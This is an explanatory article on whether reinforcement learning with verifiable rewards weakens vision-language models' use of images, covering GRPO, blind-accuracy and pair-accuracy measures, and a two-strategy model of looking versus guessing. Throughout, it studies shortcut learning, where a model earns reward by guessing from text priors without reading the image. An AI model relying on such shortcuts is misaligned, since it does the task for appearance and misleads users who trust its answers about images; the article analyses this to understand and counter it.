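# Does reinforcement learning after pretraining weaken a model's perceptual grounding?

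## How image-reading models are trained and what perceptual grounding means

A vision-language model is a language model that takes images or video as well as text. A user gives it a chart, a photograph or an X-ray and a question, and it answers in words. Developers now routinely use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) as the last stage of training these models. The model writes several responses to a question, a program compares each response's final answer with the known correct one, and training makes the responses with correct answers more likely.

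Reinforcement learning usually raises benchmark scores, but it is much less clear whether it also makes models better at reading images, and the results conflict. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026) found that a medical model trained this way answered more questions correctly than the same model without that training, but changed its answer less often when they swapped the image for another. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used an ordinary reward for correct answers on tasks whose text gave no clues to the answer, and their model became far better at finding a point in a plot.

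Perceptual grounding is the degree to which a model's answers are correct because they follow what the image or video shows. "Grounding" also has a narrower meaning. In the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), for example, it mostly means marking where an object is in a picture.

### From image to tokens

Most open vision-language models have three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into a list of numerical vectors, roughly one for each small patch. A projector, a much smaller network, converts those vectors into the format the language model uses for words. The language model then takes in the converted vectors along with the question and writes the answer. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes how the patch vectors in Qwen2.5-VL, the Alibaba model family that many experiments start from, enter the language model's context like the embedding of any other token. In the later Qwen3-VL,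 the projector merges each two-by-two block of patch features into a single visual token.

This design does not force the language model to use the visual tokens. The model can give them a lot of weight or almost none and still produce a fluent answer.

The language model also starts out knowing a lot about what images tend to show. In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) pretrained language models on text alone and attached a vision encoder afterwards. They found that reasoning ability learned from text such as code and mathematics carried over to visual problems, while perception depended more on the encoder and the visual training data. So a model can reason well about visual problems before it has learned to read images well.

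A language prior is the answer a model would predict from the question's wording and its text knowledge alone. In a simple example from *Seeing is Believing* (Ma, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a boy in a picture has written 110 as the answer to a sum. When asked what he wrote, most models reply 114, the arithmetically correct answer. To measure this effect, the researchers put each question to a model without the image, kept the questions it got wrong, and counted how often it repeated the same wrong answer when given the image. GPT-5.5 repeated its wrong answer on 26% of these questions, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL did so on 55%.

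### The order of training

*ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes the usual sequence. Developers pretrain the vision encoder, then train the projector to connect it to an existing language model, usually with the encoder and language model frozen. They then use supervised fine-tuning to train the model to imitate example answers, and apply reinforcement learning last. Some developers instead introduce images early in the language model's pretraining, which takes far more image-text data.

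Qwen3-VL's training stages used very different amounts of data. The Qwen team trained the projector alone on about 67 billion tokens, then the whole model on roughly 2.1 trillion more. Supervised fine-tuning used about 1.2 million examples. The team then trained the model to imitate stronger models. After that, reinforcement learning with rule-checked answers used only about 30,000 questions, some of them text-only.

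The team was evidently worried about shortcuts, meaning strategies that earn reward on the training tasks without the operation the task was meant to require. Before reinforcement learning, the model imitates worked solutions, and the team removed from these every visual mathematics problem that one of their language models could solve without the picture. They also added a second round of reinforcement learning that included objects in counter-intuitive numbers, to correct false expectations left over from supervised fine-tuning. Developers can therefore also use reinforcement learning to counter the language prior.

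Qwen2.5-VL was trained differently. According to *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), its post-training consisted of supervised fine-tuning and then direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The vision encoder stayed frozen during both stages. Because this post-training did not include RLVR, the model is a convenient starting point for researchers who want to add RLVR and compare the model before and after. Many of them also keep the encoder and projector frozen during RLVR. A given image then produces exactly the same visual tokens before and after training, so any change in perception must come from how the language model uses them.

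### What the reward checks

The usual RLVR algorithm is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for text-only mathematics. For each question the model samples a group of answers, and each answer gets a reward *r*. The algorithm then computes an advantage, which states how much better or worse the answer did than its group:

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

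If a model gives five answers to a question and two are correct, the rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, and their mean is 0.4. The squared distances from the mean are 0.36 for each correct answer and 0.16 for each wrong one. They average 0.24, and the square root of that gives a standard deviation of about 0.49. Each correct answer therefore gets an advantage of 0.6 / 0.49 = +1.22, and each wrong answer gets −0.4 / 0.49 = −0.82. (*MIRL* (2026) divides the sum of squared distances by the group size, which is five here. Dividing by four would give +1.10 and −0.73.) If all five answers had earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question.

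In their work on plotted points, Ye and colleagues give half the reward for a correct answer and half for the right format. If all five answers have the right format, the rewards become 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The advantages are the same as before, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the change of scale.

GRPO applies the same advantage to every token of an answer, including the tokens that describe the image. Suppose one of the two correct answers describes the chart accurately, while the other describes it wrongly and reaches the right number by luck. Both get +1.22 on every token, including the false description. If one of the wrong answers describes the chart accurately but then makes an arithmetic error, its accurate description gets −0.82. *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (2026) criticizes RLVR in general for using a single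 score at the end that credits every step equally, whether or not the step was right.

*SIVA-RL* (2026) states that final-answer rewards give no direct signal about whether a prediction rests on the relevant visual evidence. They can still give an indirect signal. If a question is hard to answer without the image, answers based on a correct reading of the image will earn more reward on average, and training will favour them. The strength of this signal depends on the questions.

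### Four claims and a test for perception

Discussions of this subject often conflate four claims about a model after training: that it perceives worse, that it relies on the image less, that its gain was not learned from images, and that its perception improved less than its reasoning. Each claim needs its own measurement, because one can be true while another is false. For example, if a model's chart reading improves by two points and its algebra improves by twenty, its perception has improved less than its reasoning but has not become worse.

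To show that a model perceives worse after training, researchers have to give it the same perceptual test before and after, with the image present, and the model must not be able to pass by relying on a language prior. Pair accuracy is a good measure for this. Each pair consists of two images and one question that has a different correct answer for each image, and pair accuracy is the share of pairs on which the model gets both answers right.

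Ye and colleagues illustrate the idea with a plot of eight labelled points. The model has to find the x-coordinate of the point with the smallest y-coordinate. In the first image that point is K8, at (−1, −1), so the answer is −1. In the second image the question is worded the same and K8 is still the lowest point, but it has moved to (6, −1), so the answer is 6.

A model that ignores the image relies only on the text, which is the same for both images. If it always picks its most probable answer, it gives the same answer both times. An answer of −1 is right only for the first image, 6 is right only for the second, and any other answer is wrong for both. If we score a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, then multiply the two scores in each pair, the model gets zero on every pair. Its average is therefore zero, although it could score 50% if each image were scored separately.

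The proof requires the model to answer deterministically. A model that drew its answers at random could solve some pairs by happening to give both right values, but on average no more than a quarter of them.

A low pair accuracy is harder to interpret, since a model can fail the K8 question by picking the wrong point, without misreading a coordinate. Ye and colleagues therefore ask about the same scene in three ways. In "cued readout" an arrow marks K8, in "find-and-bind" the question only names it, and in "discovery" the question gives only the relation, "the smallest y-coordinate". A model can get better at one of these operations and worse at another, so a claim that it "perceives worse" should always specify the operation.

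### Blind accuracy and image sensitivity

To test whether a model relies less on the image, we can measure how it performs when the image is missing or wrong. Blind accuracy is the model's accuracy when the tester withholds the image, for example by deleting it from the prompt or replacing it with a grey rectangle. The wording of the prompt also affects accuracy. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found that models did markedly worse when told to guess without an image than when the prompt left the image out without mentioning it. A comparison of a model before and after reinforcement learning therefore has to withhold the image in the same way, with the same wording, both times.

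The ratio of blind accuracy to ordinary accuracy gives credit for random guessing, so it doesn't show what share of a model's performance never needed the image. On a test with two options per question, a model that learns nothing from the text still gets about half the answers right. Asadi and colleagues read the ratio as that share, and report that four frontier models kept 70–80% of their accuracy without the images, on average across six benchmarks.

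Ye and colleagues subtract the chance level *c* from both numbers first:

chance-corrected blind retention = (blind accuracy − c) / (accuracy with image − c)

The correction makes a big difference. These are their figures for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL before any further training, on multiple-choice questions:

| Benchmark | With image | Blind | Chance | Raw ratio | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
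| BLINK | 0.493 | 0.409 | 0.377 | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| MathVerse | 0.465 | 0.394 | 0.260 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| MMVP | 0.660 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.76 | 0.00 |

The ratios come from unrounded accuracies. BLINK and MathVerse have similar raw ratios, but after correction, the model keeps about a quarter of its above-chance accuracy on BLINK without the image and about two thirds on MathVerse. On MMVP it keeps none, although the raw ratio of 0.76 makes the images seem almost irrelevant.

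The corrected figure is meaningless when accuracy with the image is close to chance, because the denominator is then tiny. Another model, InternVL3-9B, got −2.4 on one set of questions this way. The choice of chance level can also determine the result. On the yes/no benchmark HallusionBench, retention is 0.79 with chance set at zero and −0.26 with chance set at one half.

Image sensitivity is how often a model changes its answer when the tester swaps the image for another. Zafar and colleagues use a random other image from the same benchmark and call this condition "shuffled". The meaning of that term varies between papers. In *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026), a "shuffled" image is the original one with its patches in random order.

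High image sensitivity does not show that the model used the right part of the image. *ModaLens* (2026) swaps whole X-ray images while keeping the report and question fixed, and states explicitly that this measures sensitivity to the swap, not grounding of the finding in question. Low sensitivity does not necessarily indicate poor grounding, since the correct answer may be the same for both images.

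Zafar and colleagues tested a model on 100 questions from the radiology benchmark VQA-RAD. Before RLVR with images, swapping the image changed 43 of the model's answers and reduced its number of correct answers by 9. After training, swapping changed only 29 answers but reduced the number of correct ones by 17. Image sensitivity therefore fell while the accuracy gap between right and wrong images grew. They interpret this as a collapse in image use and attribute the wider gap to better text shortcuts. But a strategy that uses only the text gives the same answer whichever image is shown, so it cannot widen the gap. It seems at least as likely that the trained model had stopped switching between wrong answers when the image changed. With only 100 questions, some of the difference may also be noise.

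### Blind training and separate scores

Finding the source of an improvement requires blind training, since none of these tests can identify it. Blind training is a second run of reinforcement learning with the same questions, reward and number of steps, but with the images removed or replaced by blank ones. The tester then gives both trained models real images and compares their gains. If the blind-trained model gained nearly as much, most of the improvement did not require learning from images. This can be true even of a model that depends heavily on the image at test time. The model may have learned to reason better, or to finish its answers properly, while still reading images just as it did before.

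Comparing perception with reasoning takes another setup, because a failure in either can cause a wrong final answer. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training*, use Sudoku grids and graph-colouring puzzles, where a short text can capture everything in the image that matters. The model first transcribes the image as text and then solves the puzzle. Its perception score is the share of transcriptions that exactly match the true one. For the reasoning score, the researchers insert the true transcription and let the model continue. They don't score reasoning on the model's own transcription because a model could then score higher by misreading hard puzzles as easier ones.

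The method works only where a complete transcription exists, which rules out most photographs. The perception score also gives no partial credit. A Sudoku grid with one misread digit scores the same as one with every digit wrong, so the score could miss progress in reading digits until the model gets nearly all of them right.

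## The argument that training by reward favours the cheaper strategy

The usual reason for expecting reinforcement learning to weaken perceptual grounding is an argument about two strategies:

1. On many training questions, a model can earn reward in two ways. It can look, meaning that it reads the answer from the image, or it can guess from the text, using its language prior.
2. Guessing is easier to reach from the pretrained model.
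3. A correct answer earns the same reward whether the model looked or guessed.
4. Training therefore strengthens guessing.

Ye and colleagues hold a cautious version of this view. They think training can strengthen answers that don't depend on the image when such answers are enough to earn reward, but that the trained model may still use images when it is given them. They also count the arrow in cued readout as a partial shortcut, because the model doesn't have to search for the point.

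The conclusion does not follow from the three premises. Premise 3 is true of any single answer, but over many answers the more reliable strategy receives more reward.

### A model with two strategies

Suppose the model looks with probability π and otherwise guesses. A trainable number θ controls the choice through π = σ(θ), where σ(θ) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) turns any number into a probability. Looking gives the right answer with probability p_L, and guessing does so with probability p_G. The expected reward is

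J = π·p_L + (1 − π)·p_G

Training moves θ in the direction that raises J. The derivative of J with respect to π is p_L − p_G, and the derivative of π with respect to θ is π(1 − π), so

dJ/dθ = π(1 − π)(p_L − p_G)

A blind guess on a yes/no question is right half the time, so p_G = 0.50. Suppose the model looks on 20% of its attempts. If looking succeeds 60% of the time, the derivative is 0.16 × 0.10 = +0.016, and training makes looking more common. If looking succeeds only 45% of the time, the derivative is 0.16 × (−0.05) = −0.008, and training makes looking less common.

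The sign of the derivative depends only on which strategy succeeds more often. Premise 2 affects the speed of the change. With p_L = 0.60, the derivative is 0.025 when the model looks half the time but only about 0.001 when it looks 1% of the time. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derive an update of the same form for good and bad answers, and show that GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the size of this update on a question but not its direction.

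Ye and colleagues estimate something close to p_L − p_G for real questions. They sample 16 responses with the image and 16 without it, then subtract the second success rate from the first. The result is not exactly p_L − p_G, because a model that has the image may still guess.

If the two strategies succeed equally often, the derivative is zero and neither gains. Rad and colleagues get a different result for ties, because they treat wrong answers as a separate option that the model can learn to avoid. Suppose that on one question 40% of a model's responses are correct guesses, 20% are correct because it looked, and 40% are wrong. The average reward is 0.6. In ordinary policy-gradient training, each option's score (the number that sets its probability) changes in proportion to its current probability times its reward minus the average:

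| Response | Probability | Reward | Change in score | Probability after one step of size 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct guess | 0.40 | 1 | +0.16 | 0.469 |
| Correct by looking | 0.20 | 1 | +0.08 | 0.217 |
| Wrong | 0.40 | 0 | −0.24 | 0.314 |

Both correct options become more likely, but guessing gains most of the probability that wrong answers lose. Rad and colleagues prove that under an idealised version of GRPO, the correct option with the highest starting probability eventually gets all the probability. The original argument therefore holds when looking and guessing are equally reliable, because a higher starting probability is then enough for guessing to win.

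Xu (2026), in *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, tested what happens when premise 3 is false. He trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL with GRPO on questions about videos and measured the share of its answers that stayed the same when he shuffled the frames. With a reward for correctness and format, this share rose from 0.75–0.78 to about 0.91. He then subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever an answer was correct but unchanged by shuffling. With the strongest penalty, the share settled around 0.48.

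So the reward does influence which strategy is used, at least by this model. But the penalty can also fall on correct answers reached by watching the video, because some questions have the same answer in any frame order. With the strongest penalty, a correct answer to one of these questions scored −1, while a wrong answer in the right format scored 0.1. As one would expect, accuracy also fell, from 0.82 to 0.55.

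### A skill that is seldom used

So far p_L has been fixed, but training can also make the model better at looking. Let a second trainable number φ control this skill, so that the success rate of looking is p_L(φ). Only the first term of J depends on φ, which gives

dJ/dφ = π·p_L′(φ)

where p_L′ is how quickly the success rate rises as φ increases. If the model looks on 1% of its attempts, the skill gets a fiftieth of the training signal it would get if the model looked on half of them.

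Suppose looking succeeds with probability p_L(φ) = 0.9·σ(φ), starting at φ = 0, while guessing always succeeds 50% of the time. Looking succeeds 45% of the time at first but could approach 90% with enough practice. The best policy would be to always look, but the first update makes looking rarer because it starts out worse than guessing.

Whether training finds the better policy depends on whether p_L passes 0.50 in time. If θ and φ each move at a rate equal to their own derivative, p_L takes about 2 units of training time to pass 0.50 when the model starts by looking half the time, 10 units when it starts at 10%, and 100 units when it starts at 1%. If the run stopped after 50 units, the model that started at 1% would still be guessing, and would look slightly less often than it did at the start.

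Both derivatives contain the factor π, so a low starting probability slows the decline in how often the model looks as much as it slows the improvement in its skill at looking. In the 10% case, the model still looks on about 9.8% of attempts when looking starts to earn more reward than guessing, and training favours looking from then on. If the skill were harder to learn, so that φ moved fifty times more slowly, the share of looking would fall to about 3% before it began to rise, and that point would take roughly a hundred times as long to reach.

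Real training also uses small samples. At π = 0.01, a group of five responses has a 95% chance of containing no attempt at looking, in which case the model learns nothing about looking from that group.

Schaul, Borsa and colleagues described this coupling between performance and learning in *Ray Interference* (2019), well before RLVR. They compared reinforcement learning with supervised learning on a simple choice task. If the model currently picks the right action with probability *u*, the reinforcement learning update contains the factor *u*(1 − *u*), and the supervised update contains only 1 − *u*. At *u* = 0.05, these factors are 0.0475 and 0.95, a twentyfold difference. Supervised training shows the model the right action every time, but in reinforcement learning the model has to try that action first.

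They also found that when two skills share parameters and interfere, improvement in the stronger skill can stall or reverse progress on the weaker one. The skills they studied belonged to different situations, so the result doesn't apply directly to two strategies for the same question.

### Choosing by question, and mixing

Using a single probability π for all questions is a big simplification, because a model can learn to look at the image for some questions and guess on others. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) saw a model choose its strategy by type of question in a text-only experiment. They invented an arithmetic with relabelled numbers and taught a small language model to solve problems in it both forward from the start and backward from the result. Working forward suits problems that ask for a result, and working backward suits those that ask for an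 unknown input.

After supervised fine-tuning, the model picked between the two methods at random. Reinforcement learning trained it to match the method to the problem, and accuracy rose to at least 95% on both types of problem. Models that had learned only the forward method levelled off at about 60%, and those that had learned only the backward method at about 50%. No new method appeared in any run. The model also got better at carrying out the methods it had, but this contributed less than choosing the right one.

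When 90% of the training problems suited forward reasoning, the model reasoned forward about 90% of the time and still solved nearly everything. A model trained mostly on questions that don't need the image could likewise guess more often overall but still use the image when necessary. More guessing during training therefore doesn't prove that its perception has worsened. But the wording of these arithmetic problems shows which method fits, while a question about a photograph often gives no sign that the expected answer is wrong this time.

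Models can also combine both sources within one answer. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) asked six vision-language models for the position of a marker on a ruled line. The image showed the marker, and a sentence gave a range that disagreed slightly with it. All six models gave the image more weight in the conditions where an ideal reader would, though less strongly than the ideal reader. These averages look like mixing, but 39–78% of the answers were exactly the midpoint of the range in the sentence, so many must have come from the text alone, which is closer to the two-strategy picture.

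### What "cheap" can mean

It isn't obvious what a model saves by guessing, which researchers often call the "cheap" strategy. The model processes the image tokens whether or not its answer depends on them. At least four kinds of savings are possible, and most of them are not part of the training objective.

Looking at the image may require a longer response, for example one that describes the chart before calculating. The extra length lowers the reward directly only if the developer includes a length term. *CapRL++* (2026), which trains models to write captions, uses a term that gives full marks up to a certain length and then declines steadily to zero. The reward used by Ye and colleagues has no such term, so a long correct answer earns as much as a short one. A hard limit on length can still penalise looking indirectly, because a response cut off before its final answer earns nothing for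 correctness.

Finding the lowest point in a plot and then reading its coordinate probably takes more steps inside the network than recalling a typical answer. The standard reward doesn't penalize these extra steps, and a model of this kind runs every token through the same layers, so ignoring the image doesn't save computation. Extra steps can matter only if they make a strategy less reliable or harder to learn, which in the two-strategy model means a lower p_L or a smaller p_L′.

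**Distance from the starting model.** Many training recipes subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, measured by a quantity called KL divergence and weighted by a number β. As *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives, the best policy under this objective gives each option a probability proportional to

starting probability × e^(reward/β)

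We can apply this to the two strategies, using their average rewards. Suppose the model starts by looking 10% of the time, with p_L = 0.60 and p_G = 0.50. With β = 0.05, the odds of looking rise from 1:9 to (1/9) × e² ≈ 0.82, so the model looks about 45% of the time. Without the penalty, the best policy would be to look every time. In this example, the penalty keeps guessing more common than looking, even though guessing is the worse strategy. If both strategies succeed equally often, the penalised optimum keeps the odds at 1:9, so the model still looks 10% of the time.

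*Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), however, sets β to zero in its GRPO training, which removes the explicit penalty for moving away from the starting model.

The starting point still matters. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained language and robot models without a KL penalty and found that reinforcement learning changed them less than supervised fine-tuning did for the same gain on the new task. In a small test where any even digit counted as a correct label for a handwritten even number, reinforcement learning tended towards the accurate solutions closest to the starting network. They attribute this to the model learning only from responses it already produces.

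This fits badly with Rad and colleagues' prediction that the model ends up always guessing. In the example with the table, the closest fully correct policy would keep two correct guesses for every correct answer reached by looking. On either account, looking overtakes guessing only if it succeeds more often.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the right label, from its availability, which is how easily the network can extract it from the input. The paper takes the term "shortcut" from earlier work such as *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). For example, an image classifier that relies on texture when it should use shape might mistake a wrinkly hairless cat for an elephant.

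Hermann and colleagues created data with two features. One gave the right label 90% of the time, and the other was less reliable but much stronger in the input. If the difference in strength was large enough, networks with nonlinear layers learned to rely more on the less reliable feature. Linear networks showed little of this bias. In a version with pictures, an image classifier relied more on the colour of a large shape than on the more reliable colour of a small one.

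In the two-strategy model, p_L and p_G correspond to predictivity. J has no term for availability, which can affect the outcome only through the starting value of π or how quickly looking improves. If what Hermann and colleagues found also holds for RLVR, training could favour guessing even where looking is more accurate, which the equation for dJ/dθ rules out. We can't assume that it does hold, because they trained classifiers on labelled examples. Predictivity and availability are also harder to separate in practice than in their definitions. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut's measured availability rose when the researchers made it more predictive.

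### Where the model starts

Sarch, Saha and colleagues (2025) argue directly for premise 2, the claim about pretrained models, in *Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Visual Reasoning*. They hypothesise that pretrained vision-language models are heavily biased towards abstract, language-based strategies, and that a reward for the final answer and format amplifies whatever scores well.

They counted visual behaviours in the written reasoning of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL on spatial questions. Before training, the model referred to an average of 1.44 image regions per question, checked something against the image 0.14 times, and never went back to correct itself. After ordinary GRPO, it referred to 1.8 regions, still never corrected itself, and no longer set visual subgoals, such as finding a particular object before going on.

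The number of regions mentioned went up, which does not fit a simple decline in grounding. The counts also cover only what the model writes down, so they can miss uses of the image that it doesn't mention and include regions it hasn't read properly. The results are compatible with the hypothesis, but they don't show that the starting bias caused the change.

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the starting point more directly in text models. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, they rewarded models for producing one film quotation. With an all-or-nothing reward, copies first fine-tuned to make the quotation more likely learned it quickly, while copies fine-tuned to make it almost impossible never learned it. Among unmodified models, one that initially produced the quotation about 3.5% of the time made no progress for 40 steps and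 then learned it. A smaller model that produced it about 0.5% of the time failed, although its size may have contributed. Partial credit for near misses could let models learn the quotation despite a low starting probability.

*Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025) reports a result that looks much like the sign rule. The task is to compute probabilities in a network of causes and effects, and the careful method is to sum over the unknown variables, ideally one step at a time. Models with 7 and 32 billion parameters moved towards the step-by-step method during RLVR, while models with 3 billion parameters avoided summing after training. The paper suggests this may be because the smaller models had mostly failed at summing before training. A careful strategy that a model can't yet carry out well has a low p_L, and training makes the model stop using it.

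Researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning only selects among things a model can already do. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, concludes that it mostly selects among existing behaviours on tasks where the starting model already succeeds, but may produce new behaviour on tasks at the edge of the model's ability.

Before RLVR, a model's probability of using the image is probably not tiny. The chance-corrected MMVP figures showed that the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL lost all its above-chance accuracy without the image, so it already relied heavily on the image for such questions. A shortage of attempts is more plausible for specific habits, such as going back to check a reading. Sarch and colleagues never saw their model correct itself before training, so the reward had no self-correction to amplify.

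### When the picture is the shortcut

If a model learns to guess from text because guessing is sufficient and easy to learn, it should learn to rely on the image alone where the image is sufficient. This happens in robotics, where a vision-language-action model receives camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the problem to people collecting robot data by repeating one task in one scene. When a cabinet is in view, the instruction is almost always "open the cabinet", so the model can ignore it.

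Lian and colleagues express this as a bound:

I(instruction; action | scene) ≤ H(instruction | scene)

The left side is the information the action gives about the instruction once we know the scene, and the right side is how uncertain the instruction is given the scene. If each scene has a single task, the right side is zero, and the instruction adds no information beyond the scene. If each scene has ten equally common tasks, the right side is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.

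On 24 household tasks, a model trained without instructions succeeded 44.6% of the time, and the ordinary version succeeded 47.8% of the time. On LIBERO-Goal, a benchmark in which the same scene can come with several tasks, the success rates were 9.8% and 97.4%.

Xie and Alanwar gave trained robot models an instruction for a different task in the same scene. OpenVLA-OFT followed the new instruction 97% of the time on LIBERO-Goal, but almost never on a benchmark where the arrangement of objects was enough to identify the task. π0.5 followed it 97% of the time on LIBERO-Goal and 28% of the time on the other benchmark. The same redundancy in the data can therefore have quite different effects, depending on how developers train the model.

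Xie and Alanwar also tried to create a visual shortcut by painting a coloured square in every training image from LIBERO-Goal, with the colour identifying the task. When the square and the instruction disagreed, the model still followed the instruction on 92% of attempts, compared with 93% for a model trained without squares. Their explanation is that the pretrained model could already use instructions, and these were enough to fit the data.

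Robot models can also use language as a shortcut. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six robot models by moving the requested object or asking for a different one. Three models went to the place they had learned to associate with the scene, whatever the instruction. The other three mostly went to where the named object had been during training, even when it had been moved.

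One of these was π0.5, in which the researchers could separate two routes inside the network. When they blocked the route from the instruction to the image tokens, the number of reaches to the moved object fell from 29 out of 200 to 0. When they blocked the direct route from instruction to movement, it rose from 29 to 64. The model was using visual grounding and a remembered location at the same time, and it usually followed the memory. A single switch between looking and guessing would not produce this pattern.

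Most of the robot evidence comes from models that learned by imitating human demonstrations, without reward. It supports the general idea that networks come to rely on whichever input is sufficient and easiest to use, but it does not show that reinforcement learning makes the problem worse than imitation does.

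## What reward variance does to the choice between looking and guessing

According to a related argument, looking sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, while guessing from the text earns a steadier reward. Policy optimisation, which adjusts the probabilities of a model's answers to raise its reward, supposedly favours guessing because guessing has lower reward variance. Reward variance is the spread of rewards among the answers a model gives to one prompt.

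The training objective doesn't favor strategies with more or less variable rewards. A strategy that always earns 0.5 contributes exactly as much as one that earns 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, because both average 0.5. In the two-strategy model, the direction of training therefore depends only on whether p_L or p_G is higher.

With a right-or-wrong reward, a strategy's success probability p determines its reward variance, which is p(1 − p). The variance is 0.09 at p = 0.9 and 0.24 at p = 0.6, so the strategy with lower variance is also the more successful one. At p = 0.1 and p = 0.4 the variances are again 0.09 and 0.24, but the strategy with lower variance is now the less successful one. On a single prompt, a preference for low variance therefore can't be distinguished from a preference for success or for failure.

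Some of the confusion may come from the similarly named variance of the gradient estimate, which is how much an update would change if the model sampled a fresh set of answers. Developers try to reduce this noise. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, warn against confusing it with reward variance, but the two are linked. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, show that for two close relatives of GRPO, the noise from one prompt is proportional to p(1 − p), if the size of an answer's gradient is unrelated to its reward. A prompt with p = 0.5 is then about five times as noisy as one with p = 0.95.

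Reward variance can still affect training indirectly, through the way GRPO samples and compares answers.

### Groups that teach nothing

GRPO learns from a group of G answers only if some are right and some are wrong. If the model's overall success rate on the prompt is p, the probability of such a mixed group is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

If each answer is correct with probability p, a group of five has a 0.94 probability of including both correct and incorrect answers at p = 0.5, but only 0.23 at p = 0.95. Increasing the group to 32 answers raises the probability at p = 0.95 to 0.81.

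A model that gives the same text guess on every attempt has p = 1 or p = 0 on that prompt, so the prompt neither reinforces the guess nor corrects it. In the picture of the boy's sum, the correct answer is 110, and a model that always replies 114 learns nothing from the prompt. The guess persists because the model never samples anything better, though updates from other prompts may still change it. If one of the five answers is 110, that answer gets an advantage of +2 and the others get −0.5 each.

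*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proves a more general result for training without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The size of the expected gradient on a prompt is at most a constant times the 2/3 power of the standard deviation of its rewards. If the standard deviation falls to a tenth of its value, the bound falls to about a fifth. The average reward does not appear in the bound, so a prompt the model always gets wrong produces no expected gradient, just like one it always gets right. Adam, the usual optimiser, doesn't solve this because it rescales the update for the whole batch, and a prompt with a tiny gradient still contributes almost nothing compared with the others.

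They found many such prompts in three of the seven datasets of a text-generation benchmark, using the older models GPT-2 and T5. Reinforcement learning did little for these prompts, especially compared with supervised fine-tuning. A short supervised phase beforehand helped a lot. On some datasets, fine-tuning on 1% of the prompts was enough for reinforcement learning to reach 96% of the reward it reached after fine-tuning on all of them. For a vision-language model that always guesses wrong, the equivalent would be to fine-tune first on a few worked examples that show how to get the answer from the image, so that at least some sampled answers are correct.

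The 2025 paper by Razin, Wang and colleagues derives a minimum training time from this. The time needed to raise expected reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as the initial reward variance to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes the minimum time ten times as long. Training with a perfectly accurate reward can therefore be slower than training with an inaccurate one that spreads the answers' scores further apart. These theorems concern the speed of learning and don't predict whether a model ends up looking or guessing. They don't suggest that low variance gives the safer strategy an advantage, since they imply that it slows learning.

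### Dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO explicitly uses the spread of rewards by dividing by the group's standard deviation. With very large groups, this multiplies the update on a prompt by 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the model's success rate on that prompt. The factor is about 4.6 at p = 0.95 and 2 at p = 0.5, so prompts the model has nearly solved count for more than they would without the division.

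On a given prompt, as Rad and colleagues showed, the division doesn't change the direction of the update. This also holds on average in small groups. To see why, let *s* be the standard deviation of the rewards in a group, and ∇p the direction in which the success rate rises fastest. If we multiply each answer's advantage by its reward and average over the group, we get exactly *s*. A correct answer pushes the parameters along ∇p/p on average, and a wrong answer pushes them along −∇p/(1 − p). Since the advantages in a group sum to zero, the contributions combine to

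average update = (average *s*) / (p(1 − p)) × ∇p

The factor in front of ∇p is positive and the same for both strategies, so it favours neither. (This leaves out clipping, which limits the size of each update, and any KL penalty.) The division changes how much each prompt counts:

| Success rate | Chance of a mixed group of 5 | Weight with very large groups | Weight with groups of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
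| 0.50 | 0.94 | 2.00 | 1.72 |
| 0.80 | 0.67 | 2.50 | 1.82 |
| 0.95 | 0.23 | 4.59 | 1.95 |

In groups of five, nearly solved prompts get hardly any extra weight, because most of their groups contain no wrong answer.

Reweighting prompts can still favour one strategy if a single θ governs the choice on all of them. Suppose looking succeeds 60% of the time on every prompt, while guessing gives a fixed answer that is right on 60% of prompts and wrong on the rest. The strategies tie overall. If the model looks half the time, its success rate is 0.8 on prompts where the guess is right and 0.3 on the others. Without division by the standard deviation, the push towards guessing on the first set of prompts (0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24) cancels the push towards looking on the second (0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24). With very large groups of samples per prompt, the division multiplies these by 2.5 and 2.18, so the push towards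 guessing becomes 0.60 and the push towards looking becomes 0.52.

If both strategies succeed 40% of the time instead, the same calculation favours looking by the same margin. So when two strategies succeed equally often, the division can favour either one. The effect is much smaller with groups of five.

### Early accidents

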